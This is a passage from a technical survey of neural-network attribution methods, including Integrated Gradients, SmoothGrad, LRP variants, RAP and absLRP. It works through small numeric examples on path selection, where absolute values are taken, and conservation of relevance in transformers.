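Selecting paths clearly improves on the gradient at a single input. It does about as well as Integrated Gradients, which uses all active units but averages over many inputs.

Selecting units carelessly can switch on units that were inactive. Suppose a unit calculates ReLU(u − v) with u = 2 and v = 3. It is off, but deleting v turns it on with an activation of 2. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, found that this happens when researchers look for the smallest part of a network that gives the same response. They designed a pruning algorithm to exploit the effect, and after it removed 90% of the units in VGG-16, about 69% of the remaining ones had been inactive in the original network. For an existing method that wasn't designed to exploit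 the effect, the figure was about 8%, even with its most favourable settings.

Their alternative ranks units by contribution, measured either as the absolute value of activation times gradient or with a version of Integrated Gradients applied to hidden units. An inactive unit scores zero under both measures, so neither can select it. To test the selections, they generated images that maximised the output of the part of the network selected for a photograph of figs. With 98% of the units removed, selection by contribution produced images that still contained figs, while most selections by pruning produced images resembling noise.

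Khakzar and colleagues then calculate what they call the pathway gradient. They take the gradient through the selected units and hold the activations of all other units constant. If h2 is the only selected unit at (4, 1), h1 stays at 3 and the function becomes 2·h2 − 3. Its value is still 7, but its gradient is (2, 2) instead of (1, 3).

Freezing units makes the gradient more stable. The full gradient changes when the input crosses the line x1 = x2, which is 3/√2 ≈ 2.1 from (4, 1). The frozen function keeps its gradient until h2 turns off, at a distance of 5/√2 ≈ 3.5. However, the pathway gradient leaves out the effect x2 has on the output by lowering h1.

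### The relevance of whole walks

LRP usually reports only the total contribution of all paths that start at an input. For graph neural networks, the individual paths can be more informative. The input to such a network is a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In every layer, each node combines its own activations with those of its neighbours. A single score for an atom doesn't show whether the atom matters by itself or because of what it is attached to.

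*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) assigns relevance to walks, which are sequences of connected nodes with one node per layer. A node has several units in each layer, so the relevance of a walk is the sum of the relevance of all paths through its nodes' units. The calculation applies an LRP rule at each step and keeps the results for different nodes separate. It is deterministic, and a path through an inactive unit carries no relevance.

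Schnake and colleagues also define a version based on gradient times input, but they use it only as a baseline because it inherits that method's problems with noise and biases.

Adding up walks one by one is difficult because a four-layer network on a graph with 1,000 nodes can have up to 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, sequences of nodes. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) presents a shortcut for adding up all walks that stay within a chosen part of the graph. The relevance of a walk is a product of one factor per step, like the probability of a random walk, although the factors can be negative. Sums of such products can be rearranged as in ab + ac = a(b + c), so each shared step needs only one calculation. For five nodes and a seven-layer network, this reduced the time from 142 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. Ordinary LRP is the same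 calculation with every walk included.

In one example, walk relevance identifies a nitro group together with the neighbouring carbon ring as strong evidence that a molecule causes mutations. Scores for single atoms can't show that the two parts matter in combination.

Finding the most relevant walks is harder. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) replaces the sum at each step with a maximum, which works only if no factor is negative. In the example network under LRP-0, the path from x2 through h1 has the fractions −1/3 and −3/7, but its relevance is 1, so a search that rejected negative fractions would miss it. The 2023 method therefore ranks paths by absolute relevance, then keeps those with positive relevance.

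This search is exact for paths through single units but approximate for walks between nodes, because the relevance of each walk is a sum over many paths. The approximation was accurate with the γ-rule when γ was at least 0.2, but poor with LRP-0.

In the largest test, a network predicted who would be infected in simulated epidemics among 1,000 people. The five highest-ranked walks recovered 94% of the true chains of infection. Finding the top walk took 0.14 seconds, but Xiong and colleagues estimate that checking every walk would take more than 10¹¹ seconds (over 3,000 years).

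### Routes through the input space

Integrated Gradients also uses a path, but this one consists of inputs, not units. It runs from a baseline x̄ to the actual input x. At every point along the way, the whole network processes a different input and has its own set of active units. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of input i as:

(x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + t·(x − x̄))/∂x_i dt

In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within any region where no unit switches on or off. Each score is therefore the sum, over the regions the path crosses, of the region's gradient times the distance x_i moves there.

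If the example network's baseline is (1, 4) and its input is (4, 1), the straight line between them crosses x1 = x2 halfway. The gradient is (−2, 6) in the first half, where h2 and h3 are active, and (1, 3) in the second half, so the average gradient is (−0.5, 4.5). Multiplying this by the input changes of 3 and −3 gives −1.5 for x1 and −13.5 for x2, the same scores that DeepLIFT gives with (1, 4) as its reference. Unit h3 is inactive at (4, 1) but still affects these scores because it is active along the first half of the line.

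Other routes between the same two points give different scores:

| Route from (1, 4) to (4, 1) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −1.5 | −13.5 | −15 |
| x1 changes first, then x2 | −6 | −9 | −15 |
| x2 changes first, then x1 | 3 | −18 | −15 |

The scores always add up to the change in the output, but even the sign of the score for x1 depends on the route. The scores still depend on the route when the baseline is zero. The straight line from zero gives (4, 3), as expected from the result by Hesse and colleagues for networks without biases. Changing x2 first and then x1 gives (1, 6), because that route passes through inputs for which h3 is active.

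Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Two inputs are interchangeable if swapping them never changes the output, and they should get equal scores if their values and baselines are equal. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom (2023) notes that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves new versions under other sets of conditions.

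Averaging over several paths also treats inputs equally, but it can give different attributions from the straight line. For min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the straight line attributes the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller input throughout. If the inputs change one at a time, the output rises only at the second change, so averaging over both orders gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

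In *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution*, Jeon, Jeong and Choi consider any single path unreliable in a network with a vast number of linear regions. They average attributions over random paths on which each pixel moves toward its final value without reversing, at its own irregular pace. One parameter controls how far the paths stray from a straight line. Paths close to the line produce noisy maps like those of Integrated Gradients. More irregular paths reduce the noise on the object but can add a checkered pattern to the background.

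On VGG-16, the random routes raised the insertion score from 0.096 to 0.443 and lowered the deletion score from 0.036 to 0.019. Part of the insertion gain may come from smoothness alone. Full-gradient maps, which also score the biases of hidden units, reached 0.415 on insertion but scored 0.110 on deletion, worse than Integrated Gradients.

This method calculates gradients at randomly chosen inputs. At each input, the forward activations determine which units are active, as they do for a single gradient.

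### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad stays close to the original input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to an image many times and average the gradients:

(1/n) · Σ_k ∇f(x + noise_k)

They had followed the gradient of one pixel along a line between two images that look identical to people. The derivatives for its red, green and blue values changed substantially along the way, although the classifier labeled every image in between correctly. They concluded that a local average of the gradient would be more meaningful than its value at any single point.

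The example network has the same problem near x1 = x2, where its gradient jumps from (1, 3) to (−2, 6). If each input receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, h1 is active in 53% of the noisy copies of (1.01, 1) and in 47% of the copies of (0.99, 1). The average gradients are (−0.42, 4.42) and (−0.58, 4.58), so the jump has almost disappeared. A unit can now be partly active, meaning that it is active for some copies and inactive for others.

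However, the averaged gradient no longer describes very small changes. At (1.01, 1), a tiny increase in x1 raises the output at a rate of 1, but SmoothGrad gives x1 a negative score. SmoothGrad in effect explains a blurred version of the network. The blurring makes little difference far from the boundary. At (4, 1), for example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves the gradient at (1, 3).

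Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and found that using more than 50 noisy copies changed the maps little. They inspected maps for 200 random images and found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Training the network on noisy images also made its maps cleaner, and combining this training with SmoothGrad worked best. They judged the maps by eye, and they acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might accurately show what the network uses.

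The noise can also push inputs outside their valid range. If the inputs of the example network must lie between 0 and 5, 20% noise has a standard deviation of 1. At (4, 1), x1 then exceeds 5 in about 16% of the copies, and x2 falls below 0 just as often. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such samples add noise to the map, and estimates that they made up about 12.6% of the samples in one experiment.

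## Where is the absolute value taken?

Gradient sensitivity takes the absolute value of the derivatives after the backward pass. The pass itself preserves signs, so opposing effects cancel. Standard LRP does not take an absolute value, so its heatmaps can show both positive and negative relevance. Taking the absolute value earlier in gradient sensitivity changes the scores, as does averaging several maps before taking it.

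### One score per pixel

A colour pixel has three input values (red, green and blue), so the backward pass produces three scores, which must be combined into one for a heatmap. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three. Samek and colleagues used both this maximum and the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) in their evaluation. For LRP, they added the three relevances with their signs.

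The choice can reverse the order of two pixels:

| Way of combining channels | Scores (0.5, −2, 1) | Scores (1.2, 1.2, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum absolute value | 2 | 1.2 |
| Euclidean norm | 2.29 | 2.08 |
| Sum of squares | 5.25 | 4.32 |
| Sum of absolute values | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Signed sum | −0.5 | 3.6 |

If the scores are derivatives, each row measures a different effect on the output. The maximum is the strongest effect of changing a single channel. The Euclidean norm is the largest effect of any small colour change of a fixed length. The signed sum is the effect of raising all three channels equally, so slightly brightening the first pixel lowers the output at a rate of 0.5. If the scores are relevances, the signed sum is the pixel's total share of the output, and only this sum keeps the heatmap's total equal to the total over all input values.

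Squaring the norm leaves the order of the pixels unchanged but exaggerates the differences. In the example network, x2 gets 75% of the total with the absolute derivatives (1, 3) and 90% with their squares (1, 9).

This choice affects benchmark results. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* found no consensus on how to combine channels, so it tried ten ways for every method and reported the best result. One of its measures is the share of the heatmap's total that falls on the object in question. Squared norms did best on this measure, as expected if the strongest pixels lie on the object. For example, if one pixel on the object scores 3 and three pixels elsewhere score 1 each, the object's share is 50%. Squaring the scores raises it to 75% without changing the explanation. Taking the maximum across channels did best on a second measure, which uses only the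 order of the pixels. Both measures need non-negative heatmaps, so LRP's relevance scores lost their signs in this benchmark too.

### Absolute values inside the backward pass

At x = (4, 1), the derivative for x1 in the example network is the sum of −1 through h1 and 2 through h2. The derivative for x2 is the sum of 1 and 2. Taking absolute values earlier prevents the two effects of x1 from cancelling:

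| Where the signs disappear | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the gradient pass | 1 | 3 |
| At every weight, with the same units active | 3 | 3 |
| At every path's contribution (input times weights) | 12 | 3 |
| At the end of the LRP-0 pass | 4 | 3 |

The scores (3, 3) come from an ordinary backward pass that uses the absolute value of each weight. They are upper limits on the size of the derivatives, and a derivative reaches its limit only if all paths from that input have the same sign, which is true of x2 but not x1. The scores (12, 3) add up the sizes of the contributions along all active paths, so x1 gets 4 + 8 = 12, although half of the 8 only offsets the −4. Such scores measure how much an input is involved in the calculation rather than its net effect. The two can differ greatly in a deep network, where positive and negative paths largely cancel.

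The opposite approach discards the magnitudes and keeps the signs. *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* (2025) does this for a program that scores a 3 × 3 grid of numbers. The centre value x5 enters the score as x5 − x5·x2, so its derivative is 1 − x2. With x2 = 2 the derivative is −1, but with x2 = 0.5 it would be 0.5. A backward pass that uses only signs therefore can't determine the sign for x5, because it adds a positive term to a negative one. When it does return a definite sign, that sign holds for any magnitudes as long as the inputs keep their signs. On the active paths of the example network, it would return a plus for x2 and no definite sign for x1.

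### LRP rules that use magnitudes

The αβ-rule separates positive from negative contributions, but it takes no absolute values. A unit that contributes negatively to the output still receives negative relevance when β is above zero, and the positive and negative messages that reach a unit in the layer below can cancel.

Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) object to this cancellation in *Relative Attributing Propagation*. They ran the positive and negative parts of the rule separately on a photograph of a dog and found high scores in the same places on the dog. When they added the two parts together, most of the scores cancelled, leaving positive and negative pixels scattered close together. They argue that a unit with large contributions of both signs plays a major role and should score highly.

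Their method, Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP), has three steps:

1. In the last layer, it replaces each unit's contribution to the output with its absolute value and rescales the results so that they add up to the output score.
2. In each layer below, it sends relevance to units with positive contributions and a further, smaller amount to units with negative contributions. Both kinds of message are positive at first.
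3. It adds up the further amount, which exceeds what the layer above had to give, and subtracts it in equal parts from all active units.

In the example network, the contributions −3 and 10 become 3 and 10, and rescaling to a total of 7 gives h1 a relevance of 1.62 and h2 a relevance of 5.38. Unit h1 has positive relevance even though it lowers the output. RAP uses the z^B-rule for the inputs, but if they were another hidden layer, the second step would give them relevances of (5.92, 1.40). These add up to 0.32 more than 7, so the third step would subtract 0.16 from each, leaving (5.76, 1.24). If a unit's relevance is smaller than the amount subtracted, it becomes negative.

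Nam and colleagues turned VGG-16 heatmaps into object outlines and compared them with outlines drawn for 4,276 ImageNet images. RAP classified 79.2% of the pixels correctly as object or background, against 75.4% for the z⁺-rule and 73.0% for the αβ-rule with α = 2. This shows that RAP's positive scores cover objects well, though a network may not need the whole object to recognise it.

Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, criticise RAP's equal subtraction as arbitrary. Their own rule, absLRP, keeps only positive contributions and divides them by the size of the pre-activation:

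v_ij = (a_i w_ij)⁺ / |z_j|

They motivate it with a small network in which both inputs are 1:

- h1 = 2·x1 − x2
- h2 = 6·x2 − 5·x1
- f = h1 + h2

Both hidden units equal 1 and the output is 2. The z⁺-rule gives each input a relevance of 1. Vukadin and colleagues consider this wrong because the contributions to h2 are much larger than those to h1, with absolute values that add up to 11 for h2 and 3 for h1. Their rule gives the inputs 2 and 6, or 25% and 75% after rescaling, but it omits the contribution of −5 by which x1 lowers the output. LRP-0 includes this contribution and gives the inputs −3 and 5.

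The absolute value in the formula has no effect at an active ReLU unit because the unit's pre-activation is already positive. The denominator there cancels with the unit's activation, as in LRP-0. In a ReLU network without biases, absLRP therefore sums the input times the weights along each active path on which every contribution is positive. For the example network this gives (8, 2), which adds up to 10 instead of 7. The absolute value makes a difference only where pre-activations can be negative without turning a unit off, as in many layers of a transformer.

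Vukadin and colleagues also designed a new measure of quality, which multiplies two scores. The first checks whether a heatmap agrees with the regions that matter most when one masks the image step by step, and whether it changes in line with the output. The second puts four images together in a mosaic and checks whether the relevance for one image's class stays on that image. The results for ImageNet, where higher is better, include:

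| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| absLRP | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.075 |
| Contrastive LRP | 0.120 | 0.283 | – |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.207 | 0.127 | – |
| RAP | 0.097 | 0.001 | – |
| z⁺-rule | 0.001 | – | – |
| HiResCAM | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.047 |

ViT-Base is a vision transformer. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation heatmap. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, the difference between absLRP and contrastive LRP was not statistically significant.

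absLRP's lead over the z⁺-rule comes only partly from its new rule. absLRP also starts the backward pass with 1 for the target class and a small negative value for every other class, an idea from contrastive LRP. The scores for contrastive LRP suggest that this start makes a large difference by itself. The measure also uses only the positive part of each heatmap, so a method gains nothing from identifying evidence against a class. In an established test that removes the highest-scoring pixels first, absLRP was among the best methods on VGG-16 but second worst of eight on ViT-Base.

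### Averaging before or after

In the example network, LRP-0 assigns x1 a relevance of 3 at x = (3, 1), because h1 is active, and −3 at x = (1.5, 3), because h3 is active. Adding these scores gives 0, while adding their absolute values gives 6.

| Order of operations | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the signed relevances | 0 | 21 |
| Take absolute values, then add | 6 | 21 |

The signed total correctly shows that x1 has no consistent direction of effect, but it would mislead someone deciding whether the network needs x1. The 1994 work on removing inputs from networks therefore squared the derivatives or took their absolute values before averaging over the training set. Baehrens and colleagues kept the signs when they averaged gradients over chemical compounds, because they wanted to know which substructures raise the predicted risk.

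The same choice arises within a single image. Simonyan and colleagues averaged the absolute values of maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image, so opposite signs could not cancel. Grad-CAM averages the signed derivatives over all positions in a feature map to obtain that map's weight. *Abs-CAM* (2022) takes absolute values first, so derivatives of 3 and −3 at two positions give an average of 3 instead of 0. The weight no longer shows whether the feature supports the class or opposes it. Khakzar and colleagues added an absolute value to Grad-CAM before its sum over feature maps, which raised the average correlation between the heatmaps for an image's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes from 0.03 to 0.69.

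SmoothGrad averages the derivatives before taking any absolute values. At x = (1.01, 1) in the example network, with the noise used earlier, its score for x1 is −0.42. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 1.47, because the derivative is 1 in some noisy copies and −2 in others. For x2, whose derivative is positive in every copy, both orders give 4.42.

"SmoothGrad-Squared" can mean either order. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, square each gradient and then average, as does the standard SmoothGrad software. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) cites their paper for the method but squares the average. For derivatives of 3 and −3, the first version gives 9 and the second gives 0. The difference between them is always the variance of the derivatives:

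average of squares = square of average + variance

VarGrad uses this variance as the score. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) treats the size of the gradient as importance and lists the mean and the variance as alternative ways to combine several maps.

Hooker and colleagues tested which order works better on three image collections. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour in both training and test images, trained new networks, and measured how much accuracy fell. A larger fall indicates a better ranking, because the removed pixels held more of the information the networks need. Plain SmoothGrad with 15 noisy copies did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse than a single gradient map. Squaring before averaging did far better than both, and so did VarGrad. These two methods gave similar results, as expected, because for many images the average gradient was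 much smaller than the average squared gradient, so the average squared gradient was close to the variance that VarGrad computes.

Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single gradient map raised it only just above the random ranking. They define the plain gradient score with its sign. If they ranked pixels by that signed score, strongly negative derivatives would come last, and squaring would move them to the top. That could explain the small gain, but they do not explain why squaring and averaging work so well together.

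Averaging can distort scores even when no signs cancel. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) explains a network that marks lesions in brain scans. Each lesion covers many output points, but an input point strongly affects only the outputs near it, so averaging over a large lesion gives lower scores than averaging over a small one. The paper instead takes the derivative with the largest magnitude and keeps its sign. For the channel scores (0.5, −2, 1), the same procedure would give −2.

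### What does a negative score mean?

The methods that keep signs do not use them for the same purpose:

| Method | Meaning of a negative score |
|---|---|
| Signed gradient | A small increase in the input lowers the output |
| Gradient times input, LRP-0 | The input's present value lowers the output, compared with zero and with the same units active |
| αβ-rule with β above zero | The rule counts the input as evidence against the output |
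| RAP | The input has less influence than others |

The sign of a derivative depends on how the programmer encodes the input. Storing an image as a photographic negative and adjusting the first layer to match reverses the sign of every derivative but doesn't change the absolute values or the predictions.

The signs in an LRP heatmap can distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it within one image. Samek and colleagues took images of a handwritten 3 and asked why the digit might be a 9. The LRP heatmap was negative at the upper left, where a 9 would have a stroke that closes the loop, and positive at the lower left, where both digits are empty. A map of absolute values would highlight both places without distinguishing them. For this reason, Ancona and colleagues left absolute gradients out of their comparison of methods.

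Negative relevance from the αβ-rule is harder to interpret. At (4, 1), the rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives x1 a score of −2.8, even though a small increase in x1 raises the output and setting x1 to zero lowers it from 7 to 6. The score is negative because the rule doubles h1's negative relevance when propagating it back to x1.

In RAP, a negative score marks an input as unimportant. Nam and colleagues tested this by setting up to 4,000 negatively scored pixels per image to zero. The networks' accuracy hardly changed when they used RAP's scores to choose the pixels, but it fell quickly when they used the other methods that produce negative scores. This supports interpreting RAP's negative scores as unimportance, but it does not show that the other methods are wrong, because their negative scores are meant to mark pixels that the network does use. However, if those pixels were purely evidence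 against the correct class, removing them should not have reduced accuracy. Part of the drop may come from the artificial black pixels.

### When can the sign go?

Smilkov and colleagues found that whether to take the absolute value depends on the images. Handwritten MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive derivative marks places where a brighter pixel would support the class. On ImageNet, absolute values gave clearer pictures. They suggest that the sign there depends on context. For example, the derivatives are positive for a bright ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright one. Either sign indicates that the ball matters, so someone who only wants to find the ball can drop the sign.

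Multiplying by the input can resolve this ambiguity without an absolute value. If zero stands for medium grey, the dark ball has negative pixel values and negative derivatives, so the products are positive for both balls. This fails if zero stands for black, because the dark ball then scores close to zero.

Dropping the sign loses information when the direction matters, for example when a doctor wants to know whether a measurement raised or lowered a predicted risk. It also means the relevances no longer add up to the output. At x = (1.5, 3), the LRP-0 relevances −3 and 18 add up to the output of 15, but their absolute values add up to 21.

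*A matter of attitude* (2023) notes that there is little research on the sign in gradient maps and proposes two separate pictures, one for pixels whose increase raises the class score and one for pixels whose increase lowers it. Separate pictures also avoid a problem with showing signed gradients on a single grey scale, where a zero derivative appears as medium grey, so pixels with no effect look moderately important.

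## What does conservation of relevance guarantee?

Conservation guarantees that the relevances in every layer add up to the output score, but very different sets of relevances can have the same total. In the example network at x = (4, 1), the relevance of x1 is 5.6 under the z⁺-rule and −2.8 under the αβ-rule with α = 2, and under both rules the relevances of the two inputs add up to 7. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) value conservation because it gives every relevance a scale, so that a relevance of 2 in this example stands for 2 of the 7 points in the output score.

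### The proof and its exceptions

The relevance of unit i is the sum of the messages v_ij R_j from the units j above it. Adding up all units in the layer and changing the order of summation gives:

Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_j v_ij R_j = Σ_j R_j · Σ_i v_ij = Σ_j R_j

The last step requires the fractions v_ij of each unit j to add up to 1. Total relevance is then the same in both layers. The backward pass starts with f(x), so repeating the argument layer by layer shows that the relevance of the inputs also adds up to f(x). The proof still holds when some fractions are negative.

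A rule can break the condition at particular units. The αβ-rule with α = 2 breaks it at h2, which has no negative contributions, so its fractions add up to 2. Applied literally, the formula would turn h2's relevance of 14 into 28 and give the inputs a total of 21. The total stays at 7 only because h2 uses the z⁺-rule instead. The z⁺-rule can also fail, because an output unit with a negative score may have no positive contributions to divide the relevance among.

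LRP-ε breaks the condition at every unit. Without biases, its fractions add up to |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε), which is always less than 1. With ε = 1, the total in the example network shrinks from layer to layer:

| Layer | Relevances | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 7 | 7 |
| Hidden | −2.63, 8.75, 0 | 6.13 |
| Input | 3.21, 2.11 | 5.32 |

The stabiliser ε shrinks the magnitude of the relevance each unit passes on, but the total can still rise if it mainly shrinks negative relevance. Suppose two units have relevances of 10 and −3 and pre-activations of 99 and 1. With ε = 1, they pass on 9.9 and −1.5, so the total rises from 7 to 8.4. Biases also absorb relevance, so *Playing the network backward* describes LRP as conserving relevance only up to the share that biases and stabilisers absorb.

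### What the gradient adds up to

In the example network, the squared derivatives at the inputs sum to 1² + 3² = 10, which is the squared length of the gradient, while the output is 7. At x = (4, 3) the output is 13 and the sum is still 10. The sum also varies between layers. It is 1 at the output, 21 in the hidden layer (from the derivatives −1, 2 and 4) and 10 at the inputs.

Gradient times input does add up to the output if scaling the input scales the output equally, so that f(t·x) = t·f(x) for every positive t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t and then setting t = 1 gives:

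Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = f(x)

This is Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. A ReLU network without biases meets the condition, and in the example network the sum is 4·1 + 1·3 = 7.

Some functions scale differently. If f(t·x) = t^k · f(x), the same steps give a total of k·f(x), where k is the degree of the function. Linear layers without biases and ReLUs have degree 1. Transformers also divide vectors by their own length, which has degree 0, and multiply two inputs together, which has degree 2.

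Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, test conservation one component at a time. For a component with inputs x_i and outputs y_j, they rewrite gradient times input as an LRP rule:

R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) · (x_i / y_j) · R(y_j)

By Euler's theorem, a component that is homogeneous of degree k multiplies the total relevance by k. Ali and colleagues identify normalization layers and attention as the two transformer components that seriously disturb the total.

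### Dividing by a length

A normalization layer rescales a set of activations to a standard size. A minimal version divides two inputs by the length of the vector they form and returns the first coordinate:

f = x1 / √(x1² + x2²)

At (3, 4) the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The derivatives are 0.128 and −0.096, so gradient times input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to 0. The total has to be zero because doubling both inputs leaves the output unchanged.

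LayerNorm, a common normalization layer in transformers, subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. It adds a tiny constant δ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues prove that gradient times input passes only the fraction δ / (variance + δ) of the relevance through this layer. With a variance of 1 and a typical δ of 0.000001, that fraction is about one millionth.

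Their remedy is to treat the standard deviation as a constant during the backward pass. In the minimal version, fixing the length at 5 turns the function into x1/5, so the relevances are 0.6 and 0, and the total is correct. But x2 now gets no relevance, although lowering it from 4 to 0 would raise the output from 0.6 to 1. Gradient times input did reflect this influence, giving x2 a score of −0.384. The rule restores the total by leaving out the effect each input has on the others through the shared length.

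Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so LRP-0 can handle it. For inputs of 5 and 1, the mean is 3 and the first centred value is 2, with 2.5 coming from the first input and −0.5 from the second. Achtibat and colleagues also use an ordinary LRP rule for the mean, then pass relevance through the division unchanged, which has the same effect as fixing the standard deviation. The same rule covers RMSNorm, a variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

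### Products and attention

For the product 2·3 = 6, the derivatives are 3 and 2. Gradient times input gives 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. Halving both scores makes them sum to the output, 6.

Achtibat and colleagues justify the halving in two ways. One uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each input adds over all orders in which the inputs can change from zero to their actual values. The factor that changes first adds nothing because the other is still zero, and the second adds 6, so each factor averages 3. The other justification uses a linear approximation of the product at (2, 3), which has a term of 6 for each factor and a constant term of −6. Dividing the constant equally leaves 3 for each factor. With N factors, each receives 1/N of the relevance under both arguments.

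An earlier paper, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), also addresses this doubling. Its basic propagation rule assigns the full relevance of a matrix product to each of the two matrices, so the method rescales both sets of scores to restore the original total.

In attention, transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Attention lets each token collect information from other tokens. The output is a weighted average of value vectors, one for each token. A softmax computes the weights from match scores, each the product of the collecting token's query and another token's key.

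Suppose two tokens have single-number values of 6 and 2, and match scores of 1.10 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of 3/4 and 1/4, so the output is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. Gradient times input already assigns 5 to the values. It also assigns 0.82 to the first match score, because raising this score shifts weight toward the larger value. A match score is the product of a query and a key, so the 0.82 counts once for each, which brings the total to 6.65.

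Ali and colleagues derive a general formula for this excess, assuming that the match scores and token vectors are centred. The excess depends on twice the covariance between the scores and the vectors, calculated with the attention weights. In the example, the covariance is 0.82. Gradient times input conserves relevance only if this term is zero, which Ali and colleagues consider unlikely because the match scores depend on the tokens.

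They fix the total by treating the attention weights as constants. The example then becomes a linear function of the values, which have relevances of 4.5 and 0.5, and the queries and keys receive no relevance. Programmers can apply this rule and the one for LayerNorm by detaching the weights and the standard deviation, then calculating gradient times input. According to *Playing the network backward*, the 2026 method DAVE also holds both quantities constant.

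A constant attention weight leaves out why the model attended to one token and not another. AttnLRP therefore follows the weights as well as the values, in three steps:

1. It halves the relevance of each product of a weight and a value. The values receive 2.25 and 0.25, and so do the weights.
2. It sends the weights' relevance through the softmax with the rule R(s_i) = s_i · (R(p_i) − p_i · Σ_k R(p_k)), where s_i is a match score and p_i is the weight it produces.
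3. It halves the relevance of each match score between the query and the key.

In the second step, the first match score receives 1.10 · (2.25 − 0.75 · 2.5) = 0.41 and the second receives 0. The values, queries and keys therefore receive 2.5 + 0.41 = 2.91 of the total relevance of 5. The rest goes to the constant term in a linear approximation of the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that such terms technically violate conservation by absorbing relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the AttnLRP rules as locally conserving, which is true of the products but not of this softmax step.

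The softmax rule also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to both match scores leaves the weights and the output unchanged, but the scores' relevances change from 0.41 and 0 to 0.79 and −0.38.

### Does conservation hold in practice?

Ali and colleagues compared the output with the sum of the input scores for two trained transformers, one that classified the sentiment of film reviews and one that recognised handwritten digits from image patches. With their rules, the sums stayed close to the output. They attribute the small differences to biases. The sums from gradient times input were much further from the output, and for the digits they tended to fall as the output rose.

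Their rules cover only attention and normalization. Arras and colleagues point out that early implementations had no LRP rule for the activation functions between the attention layers. Smooth functions such as GELU are not homogeneous of degree 1, so gradient times input changes the total relevance there too.

The order of calculation also matters in software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, which applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that a deep learning library records during the forward pass. When one result feeds several later operations, its relevance is the sum of the contributions they send back. DynamicLRP normally waits for all of these contributions before passing relevance further down, because passing it on after the first would lose the others.

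### Splitting relevance at a residual connection

A residual (or skip) connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Addition is homogeneous of degree 1, so both LRP-0 and gradient times input conserve relevance there. LRP-0 can still assign very large relevance to each of the two terms if they nearly cancel.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, consider two other ways to split the relevance. The simpler one gives half to each branch. The other, which they adopt, uses absolute values. If the bypass carries s, the block produces m and their sum has relevance R, then:

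R_s = R · |s| / (|s| + |m|)

R_m = R · |m| / (|s| + |m|)

For s = 3, m = −1 and R = 2, the rules give these shares:

| Rule | Bypass | Block |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −1 |
| Equal halves | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio of absolute values | 1.5 | 0.5 |

All three conserve the total. The last two also keep each share between 0 and R, but they give the block positive relevance even though it lowered the sum. Taking absolute values inside the backward pass loses the same information.

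Otsuki and colleagues apply their rule to ResNet-50, which has 16 such blocks. They also considered sending all relevance through the block wherever the bypass only copies its input, but using the ratio everywhere worked better in preliminary experiments. The resulting heatmaps still concentrated too strongly on irrelevant regions. To spread the scores more evenly, they group them into eight levels. The scores in the final heatmap therefore need not add up to the output, although the backward pass conserved relevance at every step.

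### What counts as an input?

To check whether relevance is conserved, we must first decide which quantities can receive it. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier rules for transformers ignored one of these, the position of each token. For transformers that add a position vector to the token's vector, they use LRP-ε to split the relevance of the sum between the two. For example, if the token contributes 3 to a coordinate, its position contributes 1, and the coordinate has a relevance of 8, then the token receives 6 and the position 2 (for a negligible ε). Counting only the token's share would make the total too low by 2.

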